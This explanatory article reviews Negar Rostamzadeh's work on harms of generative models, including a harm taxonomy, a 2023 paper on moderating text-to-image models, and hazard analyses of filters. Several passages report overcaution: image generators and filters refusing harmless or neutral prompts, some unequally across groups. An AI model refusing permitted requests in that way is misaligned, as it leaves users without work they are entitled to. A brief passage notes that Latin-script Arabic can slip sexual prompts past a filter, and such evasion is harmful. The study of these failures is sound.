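# Negar Rostamzadeh's work on the harms and moderation of generative models

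## Rostamzadeh's role and the taxonomy of harms

Negar Rostamzadeh is a computer scientist at Google Research who studies what generative models learn from their training data, how they behave, and what harm they can do. She co-wrote a taxonomy of the harms of algorithmic systems and several studies of text-to-image models, which produce images from a written prompt. This work bears on content moderation, which means deciding what a model may produce or show and enforcing that decision. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) draw on the taxonomy in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, which describes how to moderate a text-to-image model. Rostamzadeh did not co-write that paper.

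Mila's *Negar Rostamzadeh*, a biography on the Quebec AI institute's website, lists two roles besides her Google post: core industry member of the institute, and adjunct professor of computer science at McGill University. An older version of the page records that she earned a doctorate in video understanding from the University of Trento in 2017, spent two years at Mila working on video captioning and generative models, and then took a research post at the company Element AI, where she studied how systems can learn from limited data. By 2020, according to CVPR Daily's *3rd Workshop on Computer Vision for Fashion, Art and Design*, she was on Google Brain's Ethical AI team, testing the robustness of computer vision.

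The publication list on ML Anthology's page *Rostamzadeh, Negar* shows the change of subject. Her papers from 2018 to 2020 cover topics such as counting objects in images and learning from a few examples. Those from 2025 include work on unlearning stereotypes and on concept erasure, which is changing a trained model so it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Mila describes her current research as data attribution, or tracing how training data influences what a model learns and does.

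Creative uses of these models feature in Rostamzadeh's work for most of this career. In 2018 Rostamzadeh co-founded a workshop series on computer vision for fashion, art and design, and in 2021 a companion series on the ethics of creative computer vision. *Ethics and Creativity in Computer Vision* (Rostamzadeh, Denton and Petrini, 2021) describes what the participants argued about. One subject was cultural appropriation. Image tools make it easier to take a style from a marginalised culture without understanding it or giving its people a say, and ownership is hard to settle when a tradition has no single author. For example, it is unclear who should share the profit if a Western fashion house reworks a traditional African pattern. The other was bias in training data, which a model learns and then reproduces in its pictures. The organisers also included a talk criticising their own art gallery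 and its submission process.

Rostamzadeh does not appear to have set out a view on AI safety or alignment in any interview or talk. Mila lists "AI Alignment" among her research topics but does not describe her views on it. The closest source is *Creative Culture and Machine Learning*, a 2022 tutorial at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its abstract covers biased or unsafe output from creative tools, including deepfakes, inequity arising from the works people make with them, and the longer-term effect on cultural diversity. NeurIPS's *Q & A* (2022) lists Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang and Mark Riedl as fellow presenters, so the tutorial is a joint statement. Her views therefore have to be inferred from papers she wrote with others, and any position she may hold on catastrophic risk from AI remains unknown.

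### The 2023 paper and the three places to moderate a model

Susan Hao, Piyush Kumar, Sarah Laszlo, Shivani Poddar, Bhaktipriya Radharapu and Renee Shelby, all at Google Research, wrote *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*. The paper has two documented links to Rostamzadeh. It cites the taxonomy she co-wrote, on which Shelby was the lead author. Google's page for the paper also lists it under the 2023 edition of the ethics workshop, and CVPR's *Third Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Creative Applications of Computer Vision* includes it in the poster session and names Rostamzadeh and Laszlo among the eleven organisers. Neither link shows that Rostamzadeh helped to write or select the paper, and her Google Research profile, *Negar Rostamzadeh*, lists the taxonomy but not this paper. The CVPR site also lists the paper at a separate event, the 1st Workshop on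 Multimodal Content Moderation.

Hao and colleagues describe three places where a developer can moderate a generative model. The first is the training data, which a developer can filter or add to. A text-to-image model trained without sexually explicit pictures will be much less able to produce them. The second is the model itself. The paper's example of an "in-model control" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The third is the set of filters around the finished model, which are separate machine-learning systems that classify content. An input filter might block a prompt containing a racial slur before the model generates anything, while an output filter might withhold a sexually explicit image from the user.

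The paper concentrates on filters because a developer can add them quickly, while changing the data or the model may mean acquiring new data, paying to clean existing data, or retraining. However, a filter does not change the model's abilities, so whatever the classifier misses reaches the user, and anyone who can run the model without the filter can see all of its output.

A filter also catches only what someone has chosen to look for. Hao and colleagues treat that choice as a matter of governance and values. They note that in practice filters may target illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or copyright violations, but miss demeaning or culturally harmful images. A developer who wants to filter more broadly needs some account of the other harms that can occur.

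### How the taxonomy was made

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) offers such an account. Rostamzadeh is the fifth of its eleven authors, who worked at Google, McGill University and the Australian National University. They posted the paper in 2022, so Hao and colleagues could cite it before its formal publication in August 2023. They define a sociotechnical harm as one that arises from a technical system together with the social conditions in which people use it. They therefore argue that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms.

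Earlier taxonomies mostly covered one field, such as cyberbullying, or one type of model. Others classified system failures, which helps engineers find faults but is less useful for anticipating who will be harmed. Shelby and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that practitioners with little knowledge of the subject could apply to many kinds of system. They conducted a scoping review, which maps how researchers discuss a topic rather than trying to settle a narrow question.

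The search began in February 2022 in the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, using phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "AI harm" and "representational harm". It returned 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. Following citations and searching the output of non-governmental and professional bodies added 125 sources. Excluding 38 sources that did not meet the criteria or had no full text left 172.

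Two researchers independently recorded how each source defined or framed harm. Each new kind of harm got a new code. The team stopped looking for sources when further reading yielded no new themes. They then merged codes that meant the same thing (such as "physical harm" and "physical injury"), grouped the rest by context, and usually named each group after its most frequently cited term. They went through the clustering three times. About four-fifths of the sources discussed more than one type of harm.

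The team merged codes much more heavily for some types of harm than for others. It reduced 14 initial codes for representational harm to six sub-types, borrowing the names from a taxonomy that Katzman and colleagues made for image-tagging systems. It reduced 66 codes for interpersonal harm to four sub-types and 68 for societal harm to five, so those two categories cover much more varied material. The authors conclude that research on representational and allocative harms shows more depth and agreement than research on other kinds. That may be partly because the team searched for both of those terms by name.

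### The five categories

The result has five categories and 20 sub-types.

| Category | Sub-type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping social groups | Outputs that repeat fixed beliefs about what members of a group are like |
| | Demeaning social groups | Outputs that cast a group as lower in status and less worthy of respect |
| | Erasing social groups | Systematic absence or scarcity of a group's people, attributes or artefacts |
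| | Alienating social groups | Failure to acknowledge that group membership matters to what an image depicts |
| | Denying people the opportunity to self-identify | Classifying people without their knowledge or consent |
| | Reifying essentialist social categories | Sorting people by narrow criteria that make social differences look natural and fixed |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss | Unequal access to housing, work, services or information |
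| | Economic loss | Financial harm, for example through discriminatory pricing or lost advertising income |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation | Frustration or estrangement while using a system that fails for one's group |
| | Increased labour | Extra effort to make a system work as well as it does for others |
| | Service or benefit loss | Reduced or no benefit from using the system |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | Profiling or selection of content that reduces a person's autonomy |
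| | Technology-facilitated violence | Harassment, stalking and abuse, including non-consensual sexual imagery |
| | Diminished health and well-being | Physical, emotional or reputational injury |
| | Privacy violation | Surveillance, unwanted disclosure, or inferences beyond what a person chose to reveal |
| Societal | Information harms | Misleading or false information, and true information that people spread to do harm |
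| | Cultural harms | Damage to a culture's stability, safety, property or values |
| | Political and civic harms | Election interference, censorship, wrongful arrest and loss of civil liberties |
| | Macro socio-economic harms | Wider inequality, exploitation of labour, and unemployment caused by technology |
| | Environmental harms | Depletion or pollution of natural resources, and damage to the built environment |

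Alienation appears in the taxonomy both as a representational harm, which concerns dignity and belonging, and as a quality-of-service harm, which is what a person feels while using a system, for example when a voice assistant fails to understand their dialect. Shelby and colleagues found no other work in their sources that set out the representational sub-type as Katzman and colleagues had. The name "interpersonal" can mislead, because that category includes harm done through an institution's system with no other individual directly involved.

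A single tool can cause several of the harms in the taxonomy. Suppose a company sells wedding planners a text-to-image tool for making advertisements, and it answers nearly every prompt about a wedding with a bride in white and a groom in a suit outside a church. Same-sex couples and most of the world's ceremonies hardly appear. This erasure is a representational harm. The taxonomy quotes someone who searched for lesbian weddings and kept seeing straight ones. A planner in Chennai who wants a Tamil ceremony has to rewrite the prompt a dozen times and may still get nothing usable, while a planner in Ohio gets a picture on the first try. The extra work and the poorer result are quality-of-service harms. If the Chennai planner's advertisements then come out late and customers book elsewhere, the lost income is an allocative harm.

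Someone else uses the same tool to make a sexual picture of a former partner and shares it, which is technology-facilitated violence, an interpersonal harm. Once thousands of advertisements show the same kind of wedding, the tool has helped make one culture's ceremony the standard, and that is a societal harm.

Filters can catch some of these harms much more easily than others. An output filter may well catch the sexual picture, because the image contains something to detect. But no single picture of a church wedding is objectionable. The erasure is in what is missing from thousands of pictures, so a classifier that judges images one at a time cannot find it. The developer would have to measure the outputs as a set or go back to the training data.

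### Limits of the list

Shelby and colleagues did not intend the categories to be strictly separate. One system can cause several harms at once, and some harms fall between categories. They meant the taxonomy to supplement an organisation's existing assessment process, and they do not give rules for evaluating or controlling harm. They warn against using the taxonomy alone to quantify the total harm a system may do.

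The sources limit it further. They were mainly in English and mostly academic, with some reports from outside universities. The team acknowledges that this literature mostly aligns with Eurocentric views and that the review leaves out advocacy by affected communities. As the example of the planner in Chennai suggests, a harm that nobody has written up in an English-language paper is unlikely to have a code. The review's date is another limit, because the team finished recording its sources in July 2022. The paper names text-to-image models as a novel technology for which there might be little empirical research to consult.

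The authors also see a paradox in listing harms. A taxonomy makes the search for harms more systematic and less dependent on what the people searching happen to think of, but it can also narrow their imagination, so that they check the 20 entries and stop. This matters more for a new kind of model, which may cause important harms that no earlier system could.

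## How the 2023 paper defines and measures safety and fairness

Researchers designed most tests of algorithmic fairness for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A bank's model, for example, predicts which applicants will repay a loan, and the bank later learns who did. An auditor can then compare the model's errors across social groups. Under one such test, equality of opportunity, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval regardless of their group.

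A text-to-image model makes no errors of this kind, because thousands of different pictures would suit the prompt "a doctor in an office". Hao and colleagues therefore look at many outputs together and measure what share are harmful and what mix of people they show. A filter, however, is a classifier. An image either breaks the developer's policy or it does not, so an auditor can count the images that a filter blocks wrongly. Hao and colleagues count how often a filter blocks images of men and of women, but not how many of those blocks are mistakes, which limits what their main finding on gender can show.

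### The experiment

The team tested one internal Google model. Before training it, they used automatic labels to remove as many sexually explicit and violent images from the data as they could. They then assembled 10,226 prompts and generated four images for each, 40,904 in all.

Of the 10,226 prompts, 5,638 were adversarial, meaning the team intended them to produce something harmful. Of these, 777 aimed at hateful content, 283 at graphic violence, 203 at sexually explicit content and 202 at harassment. The rest covered subjects such as misinformation and demeaning pictures of religious groups. Templates supplied 6,887 of all 10,226 prompts. One produced "a lawyer walks in a restaurant" and versions with a male and a female lawyer, so the team could compare results when only the gender changed.

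Separate classifiers scored the images for sexual content and violence, screened them for hate symbols, and labelled the people shown as feminine, masculine or unspecified in their gender presentation. Human reviewers checked 100 images for hate symbols, but the results otherwise rest on these automatic labels. The checks below on the paper's reasoning and arithmetic are not from the paper, but they use its published figures, with any added assumptions stated.

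### Safety and the filter threshold

Hao and colleagues define the safe rate as the share of a model's images that are not harmful, for a chosen set of prompts:

safe rate = 1 − (number of harmful images ÷ total number of images)

A developer sets a minimum, *c*, for the overall safe rate and usually another for each type of harm. The definition covers harm that a user asks for and harm that appears in response to a neutral prompt. The safe rate depends heavily on the prompts, since a set full of attacks will produce more harmful images than a set of ordinary prompts. Two models' safe rates are therefore comparable only if both were tested on the same prompts.

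The authors report the spread of scores for their own model's images rather than a safe rate, which would have required them to decide what score makes an image harmful. For sexual content, 95% of images scored below about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Violence scores were so low that the team looked only at the 1,132 images from violent prompts, and few of those scored high either. They attribute the low violence scores to the filtered training data and consider the sexual-content scores consistent with the same explanation. This is plausible, but they did not train a model on unfiltered data for comparison.

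The classifier found no hate symbols, even for prompts that named or described them. The human check also found none, but it was small. If 3% of the images had contained a symbol, a random sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty. Hate symbols are also only one form of hateful content.

The authors suggest that a developer could start by blocking the 5% of images with the highest scores for sexual content. This rule would block about 2,045 of the 40,904 images, however much pornography the model had produced. Only 812 of the images came from prompts meant to be sexually explicit, so at least 1,233 of the blocked images would have come from other prompts. The percentile shows that a conventional cut-off such as 0.5 would block far fewer images from this model. But to control harm, a developer would need people to judge what images at each score look like.

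The safe rate also does not measure how often a filter blocks harmless requests. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of needless refusals by image generators, found that models which reject more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who tracked only the safe rate could improve it by making the filter stricter, without noticing how many harmless requests it blocked.

### Diversity of representation

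The first of the paper's four fairness measures concerns prompts that leave a person's social group open, such as "CEO". Hao and colleagues measure the mix of people in the results by entropy:

H(y) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of images showing group *i*. Entropy is zero if every image shows the same group and highest if all groups appear equally often. For prompts that did not mention gender, the reported entropy was 0.31, with masculine presentations ahead of feminine ones by 11.5%.

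The 2023 paper reports an entropy of 0.31 but does not give the base of the logarithm, without which the number means little. If the images showed only two groups, an 11.5-point margin would be a split of about 56 to 44, with an entropy of 0.69 in natural logarithms, 0.99 in base 2 and 0.30 in base 10. The base is therefore probably 10. The maximum for two groups in base 10 is 0.301, so the "unspecified" label presumably accounts for the small excess. A reader who assumed natural logarithms would take 0.31 to mean a split of roughly nine to one, when the images were fairly close to parity.

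Entropy was lower for adversarial prompts, at 0.24 for sexual ones and 0.25 for violent ones. In base 10 with two groups, both figures correspond to a split of about three to one, which leaned feminine in the sexual images and masculine in the violent ones. Rostamzadeh and colleagues rightly conclude that making the model show more women for all prompts would be a poor remedy, since most of the sexual images already show women.

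Hao and colleagues recommend enforcing a minimum entropy for each prompt. If eight of ten images show only men and two show only women, the system would discard three of the eight at random and generate new images until the numbers are equal. This works for "a CEO", but some prompts imply a gender or race without naming one. *MMDT* (2025), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, includes a test for "overkill fairness" with prompts for pictures of 46 historical groups whose members were all of one race or gender. Enforcing parity on these prompts would produce false pictures, and Hao and colleagues do not explain how a system would recognise such prompts.

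### Equal treatment and counterfactual fairness

Equal treatment is meant to detect erasure. It compares prompts that leave the group open ("a CEO") with prompts that name it ("a female CEO"). With *r* as the rate at which the moderated system fails to produce an acceptable result, the condition is:

r(unspecified) − r(specified) ≤ d

The subtraction is in the wrong order. Suppose "a CEO" fails 5% of the time and "a female CEO" fails 30% of the time. The difference is −25 percentage points, which is below any positive limit *d*, so the system passes even though it fails six times as often for "a female CEO". Using the absolute difference would fix this.

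The experiment compares two groups of images from prompts that did not mention gender, rather than applying the formula. The team sorted the images by the apparent gender of the people shown and applied the 95th-percentile filter for sexual content, which blocked 4.8% of the feminine-presenting images and 3.1% of the masculine-presenting ones. The result is still useful because the filter's rule does not mention gender, yet it blocked feminine-presenting images about one and a half times as often. Hao and colleagues recommend that developers choose filters that both block explicit images and keep the gap between groups small.

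Counterfactual fairness compares prompts that differ only in the group they name. If x′ is such a variant of prompt x, the rates of harmful output must satisfy:

r(x) − r(x′) ≤ e

The team first compared all prompts that named only a feminine person (3,780) with all those that named only a masculine person (4,184). The filter blocked 3.6% of the images from the feminine prompts and 3.7% of those from the masculine prompts. The paper describes these prompts as part of the adversarial set, but they total 7,964 and that set has only 5,638, so they presumably come from the whole collection.

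They then compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for gender, such as requests for a female doctor and a male doctor in an office. The filter blocked 1.2% of the images for feminine prompts and 2.4% for masculine ones. They conclude that both comparisons show parity "within a 1% margin" and that the filter could be considered fair. But the rates for the paired prompts differ by 1.2 percentage points, which is outside that margin, and the masculine rate is double the feminine one.

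Such a gap can look small or large depending on how one measures it. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) prefer ratios to differences, partly because ratios reveal disparities even when the rates are low. As a ratio, the gap that Hao and colleagues accept as fair (2.0 times) is larger than the one they call unequal treatment (about 1.5 times). They do not give the number of matched pairs, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

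The definitions leave the limits *d* and *e* to the developer. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates "target fairness", which is a goal, from "threshold fairness", which a system passes or fails. The 2023 measures become pass-or-fail tests only once the developer sets a limit. The verdict would be much more convincing if the developer chose that limit before seeing the results and explained why a gap of that size is tolerable.

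### Stereotype amplification

To measure stereotypes, Hao and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI), which shows how strongly a word in the prompt goes with a feature of the image:

nPMI(w, c) = log[P(w, c) ÷ (P(w) × P(c))] ÷ −log P(w, c)

P(w) is the share of cases with the word, P(c) is the share with the feature, and P(w, c) is the share with both. The score is 1 if the word and the feature always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score because it cancels out.

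The test used 2,940 images from prompts asking for the face of a person from each country, as a caricature, a photorealistic image or a line drawing. A classifier recorded whether each image included a head covering. The scores were:

| | Head covering | No head covering |
|---|---|---|
| Arab country in prompt | 0.357 | −0.043 |
| Other country in prompt | −0.106 | 0.094 |

The 2023 paper interprets the score of −0.043 as showing that images from Arab-country prompts rarely lacked a head covering. This is a misreading, because a score so close to zero means that Arab-country prompts and the lack of a head covering were nearly independent.

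The scores can be converted back into approximate percentages. At 12 images per place, four in each of three styles, the 2,940 images cover 245 places. If the team counted the 22 members of the Arab League as Arab countries, about 9% of the images came from Arab-country prompts. If 3% of all the images and 14% of the Arab-country ones also showed head coverings, the four scores would be 0.35, −0.05, −0.11 and 0.10, close to the published values. On these assumptions, about 86% of the images from Arab-country prompts had no head covering.

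The model associated Arab countries with head coverings, which appeared in roughly 14% of images for those countries and 2% of the others. This supports the authors' advice to look for the stereotype in the training data. However, nPMI measures only association, so it cannot show whether a link is demeaning or simply reflects how some people dress. The authors acknowledge that human judgement would strengthen the measure.

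### Metric equity

A developer might judge a finished product by how often it completes the user's task. Metric equity is the requirement that whatever success measure the developer chooses should be equally good across social groups. For the task completion rate (*tcr*), the condition is:

tcr(unspecified) − tcr(specified) ≤ d

The subtraction works here because the measure is a success rate. If the system completes 95% of prompts that name no group and 70% of prompts that name one, subtracting correctly gives a 25-point gap. Hao and colleagues did not measure metric equity, because they tested a model rather than a product.

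Later studies of commercial image generators show why metric equity matters. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests. The prompts differ in more than the group they mention, so these gaps do not cleanly test metric equity. But Nano Banana 2 also repeatedly refused neutral requests, including one for "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". Refusals can also distort measures of bias, because an auditor can score only the images a model returns.

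*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, refused political prompts more often when they concerned non-Western countries, even after as many as 25 attempts. Google's Imagen 3 produced images for every prompt.

### From harm categories to measures

The 2023 paper turns only part of the taxonomy that Rostamzadeh co-wrote into measures.

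| Category | What the paper measures or defines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping and erasure, through the fairness measures; demeaning content in part, through hateful content | Alienation, denial of self-identification, reifying social categories |
| Quality-of-service | Loss of service, through metric equity, but with no results | Frustration and extra effort for users |
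| Interpersonal | Sexual and violent content, which can overlap with abuse | Consent, privacy and loss of control; harassment has prompts but no results |
| Allocative | Nothing | Lost opportunities and income |
| Societal | Nothing | All five sub-types; misinformation has prompts but no results |

The remaining harms are mostly ones a classifier can detect in an image or a set of images. A classifier may give the same score to a sexual picture of a consenting adult and one made to humiliate a former partner, because the pictures differ in who is shown and how someone uses them. Lost income and damage to a culture are even further removed from what an image shows. Hao and colleagues present their three safety harms as examples and advise developers of real systems to cover many more.

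The 2023 experiment also relies on inferring gender from physical appearance, which Shelby and colleagues warn in their taxonomy can make social categories look natural and fixed. The people in its images are not real, so nobody is personally misclassified, but the results still reduce gender to what a classifier recognises as masculine or feminine.

### Biased filters or biased images?

The filter blocked 4.8% of feminine-presenting images and 3.1% of masculine-presenting ones. It may wrongly flag images of women more often, or the model may produce more sexual images of women. A developer would correct the filter in the first case and the model or its data in the second.

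In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three filters on photographs that contained nothing explicit, so every flag was a mistake. All three flagged women more often than men, by as much as 17.9 percentage points. One of the three was the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera.

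In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the 2023 paper, five or six trained raters judged each of 1,125 prompts and its image separately. The team then counted cases where the image was more sexual or violent than the prompt. Images of women were oversexualised significantly more often than images of men, but there was no significant gender difference for violence. Because people made these judgements, a biased filter cannot explain the result. The 2023 gap may therefore come partly from the model. To separate the model's effect from the filter's, someone would have to judge which of the blocked images were actually explicit.

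The direction of bias can also differ between filters. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared older filters with newer models that examine an image and explain their decision in words. Two of the models were stricter on images of men and two on images of women. Reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though the written explanations made decisions easier to inspect. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a filter to compare how sexualised generated images of men and women were, and cautioned that the filter itself might be biased against women, which is also a concern for the 2023 results.

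Text filters, which developers can use to screen prompts, have similar problems. Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services on acceptable text about nine identity groups. They divided each group's rate of wrongful flags by the overall rate, so a result above 1 meant that a service wrongly flagged text about that group more often than average. Every group except straight people and Christians scored above 1, with slight variation between services. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. For example, services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent.

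*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) also found fairness problems in four text-moderation services, using English text about gender, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and ideology. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. The systems gave markedly different hate-speech scores to identical sentences, especially for some groups. A developer who switches moderation services therefore has to test the new one for fairness, even if the content policy stays the same.

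## Finding failures across the whole system

A filter's errors often begin with people's decisions about what it should block and how strict it should be, and another team may be changing the image model at the same time. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) looked for harm in these decisions and in how teams work together. The six authors were at McGill University and Google Research. Shalaleh Rismani led the analysis, and AJung Moon and Rostamzadeh share senior authorship.

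The team borrowed two methods from safety engineering, which tries to foresee accidents in systems such as aircraft and power plants. They wanted to know whether the methods, unchanged, would reveal social harms as well as technical faults. They applied both to three stages of a text-to-image product: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and use by a filmmaker who needs storyboard pictures.

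The team drew on published documents, workshops with 15 artists, and eight hour-long interviews with people who develop, evaluate or release text-to-image models. The interviewers told participants not to share anything confidential, so the team's account of who controls what describes a plausible arrangement rather than how a particular company works.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, takes a process or product apart and examines each piece. The analyst goes through six steps:

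1. List the steps of the process, or the functions of the product's parts.
2. Work out how each could go wrong. A filter could stop working, catch only part of its target, catch too much, get worse over time, or do something nobody intended.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify how the team would notice the failure and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means the team is least likely to notice.
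6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Rismani and colleagues used scoring scales from the car industry. Their examples include:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 |
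| Prompt filter rejects harmless prompts | 7 | 5 | 7 | 245 |
| Data filter also removes records that are not sensitive | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| Nobody filters sensitive records out of the training data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

The authors estimated these scores for an illustration rather than measuring them. They rated rejecting harmless prompts as more severe than failing to catch prompts in Arabic, so they do not assume that a stricter filter is always safer.

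The most severe failure in the table has the lowest priority. Its detection score is only 2 because the team is supposed to check the data before training and would easily notice that nobody had filtered it. That score is reasonable if the check happens, but if the team tends to skip it and the score should be 8, the priority number rises from 80 to 320, the highest in the table. One guessed score can therefore change the ranking. Severity is also a single score for all users, although a failure may barely affect most of them and shut others out completely.

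For the training data, the authors followed the published description of a dataset for Parti, a Google text-to-image model. The dataset's six filtering steps remove sensitive records, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, text that does not match its image, and text that is mostly numbers. The analysis found 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications.

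One of these was new to the researchers. A filter meant to remove non-English text might also delete new English words, or words that only some social groups use. Marginalised groups often coin new words, so the model could fail to learn their vocabulary and work less well for artists from those groups. A test of the finished model would probably miss this unless the tester already knew which words to try.

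### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. STPA treats safety as a property of the whole system, because harm can occur even when every part works as its designers intended.

The analyst begins with losses, the things people value and could lose. Rismani and colleagues listed creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analyst then identifies hazards, or conditions that could lead to a loss. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, also uses STPA and explains that in a hazardous state, no loss has happened yet. For a product with filters, the 2023 team chose three hazards: an image that does not match the prompt, no image at all, and an unsafe image.

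The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. Control actions, such as a team setting a filter's threshold, run down the diagram, and feedback, such as the number of images the filter has blocked, runs back up to the team.

The analyst then considers how each control action could be unsafe, whether because nobody takes it or because someone takes it wrongly, at the wrong time, or for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe control action, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief about how the system works, and writes a requirement to prevent it. Unlike FMEA, STPA does not score likelihood.

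In one scenario from the data-processing analysis, the responsible machine-learning team, which sets the ethical and legal requirements for the data, sends them to the product team too late for it to build the necessary filters. Examining the filters one by one would not reveal this problem, because the fault lies in the timing of communication between the two teams. The analysis links the scenario to all three of the hazards it identifies for this stage: poor-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a follow-up that Rostamzadeh did not co-write, suggests that the delay may occur because the analyst who sets the requirements does not have enough time to review the dataset before the launch.

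The two methods produced similar numbers of entries, with some overlap:

| Stage | Possible failures (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

The counts do not measure how risky each stage is. The authors describe the lists as illustrative. They examined only four of the six control actions they had identified for data processing, and their FMEA of the filmmaker's work covered only three of its seven steps.

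### The prompt filter, the model and the output filter

The analysis of the combined product relates most closely to content moderation. The researchers assumed an input filter that checks prompts for adult content, a model that makes 16 images per prompt, and an output filter that checks the images.

Arabic speakers often type Arabic in Latin letters, especially in messages. A prompt filter that recognises only English words would miss a sexual request written this way. The only listed safeguard is for the product team to monitor user feedback, including complaints that the model accepts inappropriate prompts. This safeguard is weak because someone who deliberately gets a forbidden prompt past the filter has no reason to report it.

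How much harm follows depends on the rest of the product. The output filter checks the picture, regardless of the prompt's language, so it may still catch a harmful result. If the developer also removed non-English text from the training data, the model may fail to interpret the prompt. It would then produce fewer harmful pictures from non-English prompts, but it would also work badly for harmless ones. FMEA examines the prompt filter separately, so its score of 294 does not reflect these interactions.

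A prompt filter can also reject harmless requests because their words often appear alongside harmful content. For example, it might block a request for a portrait of a breast cancer survivor. The safeguard is again user feedback, but many users will rephrase the request or leave instead of reporting the error. Rostamzadeh and co-authors add that a filter built around one group's social norms may work worse for another group, so a technical fault becomes a quality-of-service harm.

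STPA also covers the teams that build the system. In the assumed arrangement, the responsible machine-learning team designs both filters and sets their thresholds, while the product team adjusts the model. Unsafe images may reach users if new filters are not ready for the launch, and filters that are ready but too broad may block most of the prompts people want to use.

Rismani and colleagues print eight of their 16 unsafe control actions for this stage. They expect either unsafe images or no image if the prompt filter keeps old thresholds, but list only unsafe images if the output filter does. They omit the problem that an output filter that is too strict also leaves the user with no image. Later tests of image filters found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, so some users would lose more images than others.

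The product team in this arrangement also never sees the output filter's results. Suppose it retrains the model to make swimmers look more natural, and the new pictures show more skin. The filter starts withholding many of them. The team hears that pictures are missing but not why, so it may change the model again when the problem is the filter's threshold. Sending the filter's results to both teams would let them find the cause much sooner.

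### How far to trust the predictions

The study covers one kind of product. None of its authors had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, though four had used the methods in training or in industry. Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Companies normally have safety engineers and people who know the system do this work together, but in this study the developers only gave interviews.

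The researchers also acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened. They compared their findings with published research, but this can confirm only failures that others had already found, not the new ones that are the main reason to use the methods. They did not compare the methods with ordinary brainstorming by the same people, so it is unclear how much the methods themselves contributed.

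A developer could test some of the predictions directly, for example by entering a few hundred Arabic prompts, first in Arabic script and then in Latin letters, and counting how many the filter catches each time. Testing whether requirements arrive too late is much harder for outsiders, because they would need a company's internal records.

The 2024 follow-up reused the interviews and artist workshops and added two medical systems, one that warns of sepsis in premature babies and one that controls insulin doses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that the steps of STPA still worked but needed adapting, for example to allow for models whose abilities change after an update. One insulin analysis produced 17 unsafe control actions, none directly related to social or ethical risks. STPA does not guarantee that an analyst will find social harms, since the results depend on which losses and which part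 of the system the analyst examines. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

Language models can now do some of this analysis, which creates further risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis. The hazards it identified include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors.

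### What researchers measure

Hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, but a developer needs measurements to find out whether it is happening. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and three colleagues, including Rostamzadeh, reviewed how computing researchers measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They found 791 measures in 257 peer-reviewed papers published from 2011 to 2023.

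Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025) published a collection of measures, with an interactive chart, in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*. For each measure, they recorded the part of the system it examines, the hazard it could reveal and the type of harm that might follow, using the five harm categories from the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. A developer can use the collection to look up, for example, fairness measures that apply to a model's outputs.

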